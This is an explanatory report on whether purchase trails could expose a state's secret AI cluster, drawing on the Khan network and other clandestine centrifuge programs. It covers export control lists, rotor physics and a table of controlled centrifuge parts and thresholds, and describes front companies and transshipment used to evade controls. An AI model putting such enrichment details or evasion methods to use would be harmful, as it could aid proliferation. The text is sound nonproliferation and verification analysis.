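# Can purchases expose a secret AI cluster? A comparison with clandestine nuclear supply networks

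## What is a procurement footprint, and why might it expose a secret program?

A procurement footprint is the trail of orders, payments, shipments and supplier contacts that a program leaves when it buys what it needs. For decades, governments have followed these trails to look for secret nuclear work, especially plants that enrich uranium. Researchers who study limits on AI now ask whether the same kind of evidence could expose a large AI cluster that a state wants to hide.

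Monitoring purchases could help fill a gap in inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, sends its inspectors mainly to sites that states have declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older form of this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, although each of the weapon programs concerned came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. Inspectors can't visit a hidden site until someone finds it, and Baker lists procurement monitoring among the methods that reach beyond declared sites, along with satellites, human sources and shared intelligence. An agreement on AI would have the same gap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks, accounting for what known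 data centers do and making sure that nobody has hidden ones.

### A centrifuge plant and an AI cluster

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs around 90. A gas centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a fast-rotating cylinder. The spin drives the heavier molecules toward the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine separates very little, so an enrichment plant pipes hundreds or thousands of them together in stages, each feeding the next. The rotor, the spinning part, must be light and extremely strong. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* describes carbon fiber as the ideal material, with aluminum and specialty steels as alternatives. One such steel is maraging steel, which is very strong and has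 a small civilian market.

An AI cluster is a large set of accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line, connected so that they can work on one task. To train a large model, engineers divide the calculation among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. *Summary* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, therefore identifies fast links between groups of chips as a sign of large-scale training. Advanced accelerators contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly enough to keep it busy. The chips also need servers, network switches, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months.

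Accelerators vary so much in computing power that a simple count of them is a poor measure of a cluster. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022. Thirty thousand chips with a third of an H100's computing power each add up to 10,000 H100e. The unit is rough because it measures computing speed but not memory or networking, so two clusters with the same H100e figure may train the same model at different speeds. The figure also doesn't show how many chips a program has to buy. A program that can get only weaker chips needs more of them to reach a given H100e figure, along with more servers and cables.

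### Why a hidden program still needs suppliers

A state can put an enrichment plant or a large AI cluster behind a fence or under a mountain, but few states can make everything that goes inside, so most have to buy some of it. A state that makes a part at home instead still has to buy the metal, machine tools and measuring instruments that the factory needs.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that export nuclear goods, learned this from Iraq's secret weapons program. Evidence of the program emerged in the early 1990s, after Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iraq had bought goods that the group did not yet control and used them to build equipment that the group did control. The group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes the case without naming Iraq.

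An AI program depends on outsiders for a similar reason. Daley's essay on arms control and AI, *Proving the Negative* (2026), calls the semiconductor supply chain behind a large cluster concentrated and often brittle. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) begins its case for monitoring computing power with the point that frontier AI requires it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tracking chips through the supply chain as more promising than hoping to detect secret data centers.

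Every outside purchase leaves records that the buyer does not control. The supplier keeps the order and the correspondence about specifications, the bank has a record of the payment, and the freight company and customs office have records of the shipment. Two standard ways to break this trail are front companies, which buy under their own names to hide the real customer, and transshipment, which sends goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. The Khan network, which sold Pakistani centrifuge technology to several states, relied on both. These methods hide the customer but leave new clues, such as a company with no history in the trade or a route that makes no commercial sense.

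A purchase may also require an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for dual-use exports, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), governments should obtain one before they approve a sale. It must say how and where the goods will be used. The buyer must also promise that the goods will not go into a nuclear explosive or into fuel work outside IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. A false statement may get the sale approved, but it leaves a signed claim that someone can later check against the facts.

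### Export control lists

An export control list names the goods that may not leave a country without a license. The list affects a procurement footprint even when officials grant every license, because it determines which purchases create an official record.

The nuclear lists grew out of India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be used for other purposes. The main exporters began meeting the next year, and the group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), now has 48 participating governments. It keeps two lists. The Trigger List covers goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, and exporting them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The Dual-Use List was added in 1992 in response to the Iraqi purchases. A dual-use item has ordinary civilian uses as well as a use in the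 program of concern. According to the IAEA circular, the group defines these items in narrow technical terms so that the list covers only goods that are "significant" and "controllable." Since 2004, a catch-all rule has also covered unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear weapons program.

Each member government applies the group's guidelines through its own law, and the group itself cannot license exports. Members tell one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and they have agreed to consult the government that refused it before approving such a sale themselves. If a buyer turned away in one country tries another, officials there may already know about the refusal.

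Advanced chips have no such club, and the main controls are American. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licenses to export the most powerful accelerators to China. It uses technical performance to decide which chips count, and it has revised the rules several times. Baker and colleagues report that over a dozen countries were under US chip controls in 2025. Other governments have added their own rules. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter Issue 60* (2025) reports that Malaysia began controlling the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips in July 2025, and that Taiwan added 279 entities to a control list that September. A list of names can stop a known buyer whatever it orders, but it can't stop an unknown front company.

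Nuclear and chip controls also differ in aim. Nuclear suppliers worry chiefly about what the buyer will do with the goods, while the US chip rules depend heavily on where the goods are going. A company that breaks the chip rules may therefore want the chips for ordinary work.

### Activity and concealment

A purchase can show that an activity exists, and it can also show that someone is hiding it. These are separate findings, but they are easy to confuse.

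To expose a secret state program, an analyst would need evidence that somebody plans a big cluster, evidence that they are hiding it, and something that connects the hidden customer with a government. An order for 50,000 accelerators is strong evidence of a planned cluster but not of secrecy, because cloud companies openly place orders of that size. If a trading company orders 500 accelerators with a false end-user statement, somebody is clearly hiding something, but the real customer could be a military laboratory, a start-up that cannot get a license, or a dealer who plans to resell them at a markup.

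The IAEA's 2019 text of the dual-use guidelines lists factors that a licensing officer should weigh. One is whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. A separate factor is whether the recipient has engaged in clandestine or illegal procurement.

Evidence of activity carries more weight in the nuclear case because of the NPT. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear material, so an undeclared working enrichment plant is a breach whether it makes reactor fuel or bomb material. An analyst who can show from purchases that such a plant exists has most of what is needed to show a breach. No treaty requires states to declare their AI clusters, so an analyst who discovers one from its purchases still has to show whether the owner was hiding it, and from whom.

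### What makes a purchase distinctive

A distinctive purchase is one that few buyers other than the suspected program would make. Four properties push a purchase in that direction.

A purchase stands out most obviously when few buyers have a legitimate use for the item. If only a few dozen firms in the world have an honest reason to buy a certain steel, a supplier can know them all and will notice a new customer. An unusual specification can also make an order for a common material stand out. Plenty of factories buy metal tube, but far fewer need it to tolerances that only a fast-spinning machine requires. The entries on the Dual-Use List use this kind of technical detail to separate the few worrying versions of a product from the many harmless ones.

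Having only a few makers makes an order hard to miss, though not suspicious, because a handful of sales departments see all the demand. The last property is a quantity that can be usefully counted, which concrete and ordinary cable lack. A count of rotors gives a rough idea of how many centrifuges a plant can hold. Accelerators are also discrete, expensive objects, so an analyst can compare the number produced with the number in known data centers. The difference is the number of unaccounted-for chips, accelerators that left the factory but whose owner or location nobody can establish.

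Goods rarely have all four properties, and which one matters most varies by purchase. Rotor-grade maraging steel has the first two to a high degree. Accelerators come from few makers and are easy to count, but they have an enormous number of legitimate users, and a secret cluster can use the same chips as everyone else.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions

A theory from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, explains much of this contrast. They argue that two features of a technology affect how hard it is to limit. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. When the two are hard to tell apart, a state must inspect much more closely to detect cheating. The second is integration, or how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector learns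 about things unrelated to the agreement, and the less willing states are to let inspectors in.

Civilian and military enrichment are hard to tell apart because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology has few uses, mostly in separate facilities, so states could accept intrusive inspections because inspectors in an enrichment plant learn little about the rest of a country's military power. In the two authors' view, civilian and military AI are equally hard to tell apart, and AI is spreading into everything. In their chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, they place AI in a "dead zone" where verification becomes impossible without exposing military or economic secrets, and they reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA for that reason.

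That verdict applies more strongly to AI models than to the machines that train them. Vaynman and Volpe are thinking largely of algorithms, training data and AI inside weapons, which inspectors could check only by seeing what states most want to protect. A cluster is a physical installation, and Daley, who uses their framework, puts frontier computing "uneasily between" missile silos, which satellites can watch, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may hold beer or a pathogen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. But its scheme depends partly on special hardware installed in data centers, and that hardware would not help inspectors find a data center they didn't know about.

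The theory concerns inspections, but both dimensions carry over to purchases. Centrifuge parts and accelerators are both poorly distinguishable, meaning that the goods themselves don't reveal their purpose. They differ in integration. Enrichment is a niche, so few innocent buyers surround a secret one, while accelerators sell into one of the largest technology markets in the world. Vaynman and Volpe warn that visible commercial activity could serve as cover for military work. They suggest that governments could separate military from civilian AI more clearly by policy, for example by running military AI on distinct hardware. That would create a distinctive purchase where none exists now, but only in states that adopted the rule, and a state that wants to hide a cluster has good reason to buy what everyone else is buying.

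## What did secret centrifuge programs have to buy?

A centrifuge builder can't use ordinary parts throughout, because the rotor spins too fast. In *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, Habib (2007) gives a centrifuge's output as proportional to its length and to the square of its rim speed, so doubling the rim speed quadruples the output.

The material limits that speed. In a thin spinning tube, the stress in the wall equals the density of the material times the square of the rim speed. The tube bursts when the stress reaches the material's tensile strength, the pull per unit of area at which it breaks. The highest possible rim speed is therefore

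v = √(σ/ρ)

where σ is the tensile strength and ρ the density. Mild steel gives about 225 meters per second, and gas centrifuges run at around 300 or more. The weakest aluminum alloy on the control lists gives about 405, and the weakest listed maraging steel about 490. Working machines fit this pattern. Habib puts Pakistan's first design, the aluminum P-1, at 350 meters per second and its successor, the maraging-steel P-2, at 500, which takes a grade slightly above the listed minimum. Carbon-fiber rotors reach 700.

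### The parts and their specifications

The centrifuge parts in the table below come from the Trigger List in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023). The metals, instruments and machine tools needed to make them come from the Dual-Use List, in the 2019 text published by the IAEA. The group has since agreed changes to both lists, published in April 2026, so some thresholds may have changed. The numbers of makers are rough estimates because the lists don't name suppliers.

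| Item | What it does | What puts it on a list | Who else buys it | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished rotor tube | Spins the gas | Centrifuge design; wall up to 12 mm, diameter 75–650 mm, high-strength material | Almost nobody outside enrichment | Enrichment firms and a few contractors |
| Maraging steel | Forms rotors and bellows | Strength of 1,950 megapascals (MPa) or more; small pieces exempt | Aerospace firms, toolmakers | A dozen or two |
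| High-strength aluminum | Forms rotors | 460 MPa or more, as tube or rod over 75 mm across | Aircraft and machine builders | Dozens, plus many dealers |
| Carbon fiber | Forms light, fast rotors | High stiffness or strength for its weight | Makers of aircraft, wind turbines, sports gear | A dozen or two |
| Rotor bellows | Join short tubes into a long, flexible rotor | Centrifuge design; wall up to 3 mm, diameter 75–650 mm | Almost nobody in this form | Very few |
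| Ring magnet | Steadies the top of the rotor without touching it | Centrifuge bearing design, strong magnet, very even field | Makers of motors and loudspeakers buy ordinary grades | Hundreds for ordinary grades |
| Bottom bearing | Carries the rotor on a pivot and damps vibration | Centrifuge design, with pivot and cup on a damper | Almost nobody in this form | Enrichment firms, precision workshops |
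| Frequency converter | Feeds the motor fast-alternating current | 600 hertz or more, held to within 0.2 percent | Users of high-speed motors | Dozens |
| Vacuum pump | Removes the air around the rotor | Inlet of 380 mm or more, 15 cubic meters a second, high vacuum | Furnace and coating plants, laboratories | About a dozen |
| Bellows-sealed valve | Controls gas without leaking | 5 mm or more, made of or lined with aluminum or nickel | Chemical and chip plants | Dozens |
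| Pressure transducer | Measures gas pressure | Corrosion-resistant sensor, high accuracy | Chip factories, drug makers | A handful of large ones |
| Flow-forming machine | Presses metal into thin, seamless tube | Three or more rollers, capable of computer control | Makers of rockets and pressure vessels | A handful |
| Balancing machine | Finds uneven weight in a rotor | Suits light, hollow or flexible rotors over 75 mm across | Turbine and driveshaft makers | A handful |
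| Precision lathe | Cuts parts to size | Positions its tool to better than 6 micrometers | Car, aircraft and medical firms | Dozens |

A centrifuge rotor is at least 75 millimeters across, so the export control list uses the same minimum for aluminum tube, balancing machines and the mandrels on which factories shape rotors. It does not restrict ordinary trade below that size.

Most of the remaining entries are needed to handle uranium hexafluoride. It is solid at room temperature, so a plant heats it in ovens, passes the gas through the centrifuges at low pressure, and freezes it out in traps at about −70°C. It also corrodes many materials, so valves, gauges and pipes need surfaces that resist it, such as aluminum or nickel. Chip factories buy many of the same valves and gauges because they also handle corrosive gases in clean, leak-tight pipes.

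### Same product, different specification

The ordinary aluminum tube used in bicycles, ladders and greenhouses doesn't require a license, but tube or rod more than 75 millimeters across does if the alloy reaches a strength of 460 MPa. Invoices in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) show that the Khan network's aluminum orders for Libya included high-strength rotor tube, which is on dual-use lists, and tube for the outer casings.

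The Dual-Use List counts any aluminum "capable of" the required strength, before or after heat treatment. This wording matters because a workshop can harden soft metal after delivery. According to the Justice Department announcement in Iran Watch's *Two Indicted for Alleged Efforts to Supply Iran with U.S.-Materials* (2012), prosecutors accused an Iranian buyer, Parviz Khaki, of seeking 20 tons of 80-millimeter rod and 20 tons of 150-millimeter rod. Both were of the alloy 7075, but the thinner rod was in its soft state, so a rule based on strength at delivery would have missed it. Khaki allegedly also wanted 20 tons of maraging steel, and he insisted on American aluminum because the customer had found Chinese alloy to be poor. He allegedly also requested an instrument to analyze the isotopes in uranium hexafluoride gas, which left little doubt about the purpose.

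Two uses of the same machine can differ in the tolerance they require, meaning the error a buyer will accept in a dimension. The German company H+H Metalform sold Brazil's navy a flow-forming machine for rocket parts in 1984. Three years later, its co-owner, Dietrich Hinze, saw the Brazilians trying to make maraging-steel centrifuge rotors on it, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. The machine worked well for rockets but could not hold wall thickness to the tolerance a rotor needs.

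Hinze later said that Iraq asked for the same wall tolerances. He had seen one centrifuge program and could recognize the requirements of another, but he still sold to Iraq. In December 1988, H+H signed a 6.3-million-mark contract to supply Iraq with a more precise machine and related equipment, in competition with Leifeld, another German maker. When Iraqi officials showed Hinze about 120 drawings of parts, he said he wasn't interested in what they were for. Few companies made flow-forming machines, so a government could have learned a lot from either H+H or Leifeld, but only if someone there had been willing to talk.

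Frequency converters are harder to judge from an invoice. A P-2 rotor turns about a thousand times a second, but the mains supply alternates only 50 or 60 times, so a converter has to raise the frequency. Manufacturers sell suitable equipment as variable-speed drives, generators or laboratory power supplies, and the Dual-Use List covers all of these if their performance is high enough. The list also covers software and encryption keys that raise a slower unit above the threshold, since the hardware alone may look harmless.

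According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, many of a centrifuge's critical non-rotating parts are easy to make and need no unique material. But a plant needs so many of them that "quantities can provide an important indication of end use." A thousand identical housings with precisely machined ends are harder to explain than a single one, which could belong to many kinds of machine.

### Matching a magnet to a machine

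An analyst who knows a centrifuge's design can compare an order with it directly, even when the goods fall below a control threshold. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis (2013) did this in *Ring Magnets* after an Iranian trading company asked on a Chinese website for 100,000 ring magnets. The purpose of the inquiry was disputed. The analyst who publicized it had removed the magnets' dimensions but left in one number, the maximum energy product, which is a standard measure of a magnet's strength. It was equivalent to about 24 kilojoules per cubic meter, below the Trigger List's threshold of 80, and some commentators doubted that such weak magnets could be for centrifuges.

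Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis looked for a magnet that a centrifuge program was known to have wanted. In 1991 Pakistan had tried to buy ring magnets for its P-2 centrifuge from a firm in Bonn. The journalist Mark Hibbs had reported the grade, which a German industrial standard lists at an energy product of 18 kilojoules per cubic meter. Hibbs then confirmed that the original order had the same value. Pakistan's magnet was even weaker than the Iranian one, and its energy product was less than a quarter of the control figure, so the threshold could not rule out centrifuge use for the Iranian magnets.

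Governments negotiate the thresholds to restrict sensitive goods while protecting normal trade. A machine designed decades ago can fall below them.

Dimensions would have been a much better test than magnetic strength. The Pakistani buyers first gave the diameter to the nearest millimeter, then to a tenth of a millimeter, and asked for tolerances of a few hundredths. Few ordinary customers would order a ring of exactly that size and precision, but plenty would order a magnet of that strength, so a match on strength adds little to the suspicion. The materials also differed. Pakistan wanted an aluminum-nickel-cobalt alloy, while the Iranian inquiry was for ferrite, a cheap ceramic used in loudspeakers and small motors. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis concluded only that the strength was consistent with an early centrifuge, and they accepted that the magnets might have had another purpose.

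### How small a bomb-making plant is

All these parts fit into a small building. Habib estimates that a plant producing 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, about one bomb's worth, needs roughly 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, which would occupy about 500 square meters and draw about 200 kilowatts.

The number of machines depends on their output, which engineers measure in separative work units (SWU). A P-2 produces about 5 SWU a year, so Habib's plant has a capacity of about 5,000. Dividing that by the output of other designs gives their numbers:

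| Design | Output per machine (SWU a year) | Machines for about 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| P-1, aluminum | 1–3 | 1,700–5,000 |
| P-2, maraging steel | 5 | 1,000 |
| Russian, carbon fiber | 10 | 500 |
| Urenco TC-12, carbon fiber | 40 | 125 |

Fueling a large power reactor takes about 110,000 SWU a year, the output of 22,000 P-2 centrifuges. A secret weapons plant can buy much less equipment than a commercial enrichment plant, so a supplier watching only for huge orders would miss it.

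Other estimates are in the same range. In an analysis written after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran Watch allows about one square meter per centrifuge, the spacing at Iran's Natanz plant. At that spacing, 1,000 machines would fill two and a half basketball courts, twice Habib's area. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that a plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

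A stock of partly enriched uranium cuts the work further. Iran Watch calculates that 1,044 advanced Iranian centrifuges, starting with natural uranium, would take 1,535 days to make fuel for five weapons, or about ten months per weapon. Starting with uranium already enriched to 60 percent, the same machines would take 45 days for all five. Both figures are theoretical minimums and leave out the time to build the plant.

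Purchases matter partly because a finished centrifuge plant is hard to detect. Habib points out that a building of this size is very hard to pick out in satellite images. Even without shielding, the electromagnetic signal from the motors would be detectable only within about three kilometers.

But a program might be able to avoid the most distinctive purchases. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls can stop. The historical evidence for this is limited, since the developing countries that built centrifuges from the 1970s on relied heavily on foreign goods. A plant would also need more of these simpler machines. If each produced half an SWU a year, matching the capacity of the P-2 plant would take 10,000 of them, with ten times as many bearings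 and motors. A state that could make all of those at home might still buy little abroad, but one that had to import them would place a great many ordinary-looking orders instead of a few suspicious ones.

### Purchases after the plant opens

A program may buy one flow-forming machine and use it for years, but rotors and pumps wear out. A rotor turning a thousand times a second can destroy itself if it loses its balance. When Iraq tested early centrifuges, its engineers put concrete walls 40 centimeters thick around them in case a casing tore loose. Uranium hexafluoride also corrodes the metal inside. If one machine in ten failed each year, a plant with 1,000 centrifuges would need 100 replacements a year, each with a rotor, bearings and magnets. The vacuum pumps would also need fresh oil, seals and repair kits.

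The US indictment reflects this continuing demand by describing the goods that Khaki sought as usable to build, operate and maintain centrifuges. Replacement parts are often less distinctive than the original equipment. For example, a repair kit for a standard pump is the same whether the pump is used in a chip factory or an enrichment plant. But the supplier can ask for the pump's serial number and trace it to the first sale.

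Stockpiles make purchases weaker evidence of a secret plant. The IAEA has been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran made 10 percent more advanced machines than it installed at declared sites between then and May 2025, it would have more than 1,300 spares. Iran could fill a secret plant with those without ordering any new centrifuge parts, and the original purchases would have looked like supplies for its known program.

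## How did purchases expose the Khan network and its customers?

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a supplier of Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company. He went home in December 1975 with copies of Urenco's centrifuge designs and built a network of foreign suppliers to get the parts. From 1987 he also sold the technology to other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). Purchases gave an early warning of Pakistan's own program, but Khan's sales to Libya were discovered mainly through spying.

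### Pakistan's inverters

In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy several inverters, also called frequency converters, from Emerson Electrical Industrial Controls, the British arm of an American company. The stated destination was an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi, but officials had reasons to suspect that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant. They could find no law to prevent the sale, so they did nothing. By March 1978 Emerson had received a second inquiry from Pakistan, with a slightly different specification that made British experts more suspicious.

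The British embassy in Washington set all this out in a paper for the State Department and asked whether American rules covered inverters. Locke, the official who received it, agreed that they might fall within the spirit of the Trigger List, if not its letter (*UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, 1978). He also told the British that the United States had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuges. American analysts expected Pakistan to make its bomb from plutonium, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). In 1974 they had judged it "highly unlikely" that a country could run a secret centrifuge program without the United States getting some indication of it, but in Pakistan's case the British got the indication.

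India's foreign minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1978), that factories making synthetic fiber used the same kind of inverter, so the inverters alone did not prove a nuclear use. However, Emerson's contract was for 12 large inverters at a total of £1.25 million, and the way the buyer had written the specification suggested a nuclear use, according to *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), part of a British Foreign Office file from 1978.

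Even a public warning did not stop the goods in time. In July 1978 Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, asked ministers about inverters that a German company, TEAM, had bought for Pakistan. He pointed out that such inverters were used in centrifuges, according to *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The next month an Emerson shipment for Pakistan left the port of Tilbury. Allaun later complained that the government had told him it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979). Britain began requiring licenses for inverters with an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz on November 9, 1978. By then a third of the order had gone, Allaun said in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979).

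Britain had taken about two years to act on its first suspicion, and the main obstacle was the law. The delay mattered because a buyer who receives only a third of an order can have enough to copy the equipment. Another part of the Foreign Office file, *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), shows that Pakistan already had similar inverters from an earlier contract, along with engineers trained to repair them. Pakistan knew enough to have an ordinary electronics company build more.

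Khan could also get around a refusal by buying through front companies. In a 1999 interview with an Egyptian newspaper, quoted by exportcontrols.info, he said his program bought mainly this way and that some of the companies were in Japan and Singapore. They charged him 15 to 25 percent on top of the price.

Once Britain and the United States took the purchases seriously, they asked other supplier countries to block them. American diplomats made about 300 such requests over the next three years, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. The requests stopped a supply of centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and one of bellows from France, though 1,000 bellows had already gone through. The US arms control agency claimed in 1981 that the campaign had delayed Pakistan's enrichment program by two years, but it was judging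 its own work, since it had helped write the requests. In December 1978 the CIA had already warned that Pakistan might succeed in getting the main parts it still lacked.

### Iran's secondhand machines

Khan's reputation as a buyer helped hide his centrifuge sales when they began. Robert Einhorn, who joined the State Department's nonproliferation office in 1991, told the Los Angeles Times that officials knew Khan traveled a lot but thought he was importing. Pakistan's program gave him an obvious reason to deal with centrifuge suppliers, even when the parts were for other customers.

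The CIA heard in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran with designs and parts. Two years later, Italian intelligence reported that Sharif University in Tehran had ordered a ring magnet from an Austrian firm. The magnet suited the upper bearing of a Urenco-type centrifuge, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* (2004). But Einhorn and his colleagues came to believe that Iran's link with Khan had lapsed and that it was mostly seeking help from Russia.

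In the mid-1990s Khan's network sold Iran the parts for about 500 P-1 centrifuges. Many came from machines Pakistan had retired, so there was no new order for a manufacturer to notice. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) recounts that IAEA inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003 and recognized the Dutch design. That was nearly fourteen years after the CIA's first report.

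### Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges

Libya had much less industry than Iran, and it wanted a complete plant. In 1997 it bought 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for about 200 more. Around 2000 it ordered 10,000 of the more powerful P-2 centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that these could have made about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for more than ten bombs. A P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the network had to supply about a million parts.

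Khan could not take that many from Pakistan's stock. His network ordered them from workshops in several countries, and most workshops saw only their own part of the job. A workshop typically imported the metal and equipment it needed, made the component and sent it to Dubai with a false end-user statement. There the network repackaged the goods and shipped them to Libya. Most of what inspectors later found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some of it more than once.

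| Goods | Where they came from | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| 14 types of aluminum component | The SCOPE factory, Malaysia | Western governments seized a shipment in October 2003 |
| Motors and frequency converters | Workshops in Turkey, using parts from Europe and elsewhere | Turkish-made parts reached Libya, which later handed them over |
| Piping system for 1,000 centrifuges | Tradefin, South Africa | Police found it packed in 11 containers in September 2004 |
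| Machine tools and furnaces for making parts | Mostly Europe, especially from or through Spain and Italy | Much of the equipment reached Libya |
| Maraging-steel rotor tubes and bellows | Tradefin tried to make the rotors and failed | None reached Libya under this order |

SCOPE (Scomi Precision Engineering) had a contract for up to about 15 percent of the parts, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's summary of research by the Institute for Science and International Security. That would be as many as 150,000 pieces. SCOPE's owners seem not to have known what the parts were for. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had weak export controls. Turkey and South Africa did belong, which made matters worse in practice. According to *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005), other members sold to companies there with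 almost no checks on the final use.

The South African order began at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Khan's main organizer, B.S.A. Tahir, asked an engineer named Gerhard Wisser to find someone who could make "certain pipe work systems" and offered him a $1 million commission. Tahir told him the pipes were for a refinery. Wisser later told police that he "couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that," according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Wisser took the job to Johan Meyer, the owner of Tradefin, who had worked in South Africa's own enrichment program.

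Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he knew the system was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said he had not known it was for Libya. Work on the system went on for three years. It weighed 200 tons and stood two stories high in an open part of the factory, where visitors could see it. An enrichment engineer would have found it one of the most revealing objects in the supply chain, but the people who understood it were being paid to make it, and visitors without that expertise saw industrial piping.

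A shortage of maraging steel hindered the network more than suspicious suppliers did. Tradefin was also supposed to make rotors, and in late 2000 a Dubai company sent it a specialized lathe for this work. Meyer's lawyer said that Tradefin gave up because it couldn't get the steel in South Africa. When Libya abandoned its program three years later, it had received many P-2 parts but could not assemble a complete machine from them. The shortage had delayed the plant without alerting anyone to it.

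### The seizure of the BBC China

In August 2003 British intelligence got a tip that a shipment was about to leave the Malaysian factory for Libya. American satellites tracked it. In early October the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter, came through the Suez Canal, and the authorities diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where they unloaded five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts. The crates bore the factory's stamp. On December 19 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons program.

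The British and American governments knew what they would find before they stopped the ship, so the parts were not what gave the network away. According to a 2004 British government inquiry, intelligence showed by April 2000 that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to at least one customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. Five months later, intelligence agencies learned that his network was mass-producing centrifuge parts. By March 2002 they knew that it had moved its base to Dubai and was manufacturing in Malaysia, and within a few months they had concluded that it was central to a Libyan weapons program.

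George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later said of the agency's access to Khan, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms." The agency most likely gained this access by listening to phone calls and reading email, according to the Los Angeles Times. There were also human sources. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who oversaw production at SCOPE, told Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment to Libya.

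Khan's need to buy and manufacture abroad still helped to expose him, but indirectly. Pakistan was a very hard place to spy on. When he moved production to Malaysia and South Africa, he had to send drawings, payments and instructions across borders and rely on people he could not watch. An intelligence agency could follow those communications even if no supplier questioned an order.

### Three and a half years of watching

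About three and a half years passed between the first intelligence pointing to Libya and the seizure. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agencies had identified Libya as a suspected customer at least 18 months before Khan's network delivered plans for a nuclear warhead, in late 2001 or early 2002. Deliveries of centrifuge parts continued for well over a year after that.

Officials disagreed about whether to wait. Einhorn said that the United States could have stopped the parts of the network it knew about "at any time," but that the officials who wanted to wait until they knew enough to destroy all of it won the argument. The agencies also worried about exposing their sources. After September 2001, Washington needed Pakistan's help against Al Qaeda and did not want a confrontation over Khan, who was a national hero there.

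Supporters of waiting point out that the accumulated evidence helped persuade Libya to disarm and gave the United States enough material to confront Pakistan's president, who put Khan under house arrest. But Muammar Qaddafi's son had approached British intelligence in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, so the seized parts strengthened a negotiation already under way. The delay also did harm beyond the warhead plans. In the summer of 2002, members of the network realized that someone was watching and began to shred papers and delete emails, which later made it harder to tell whether there had been other customers.

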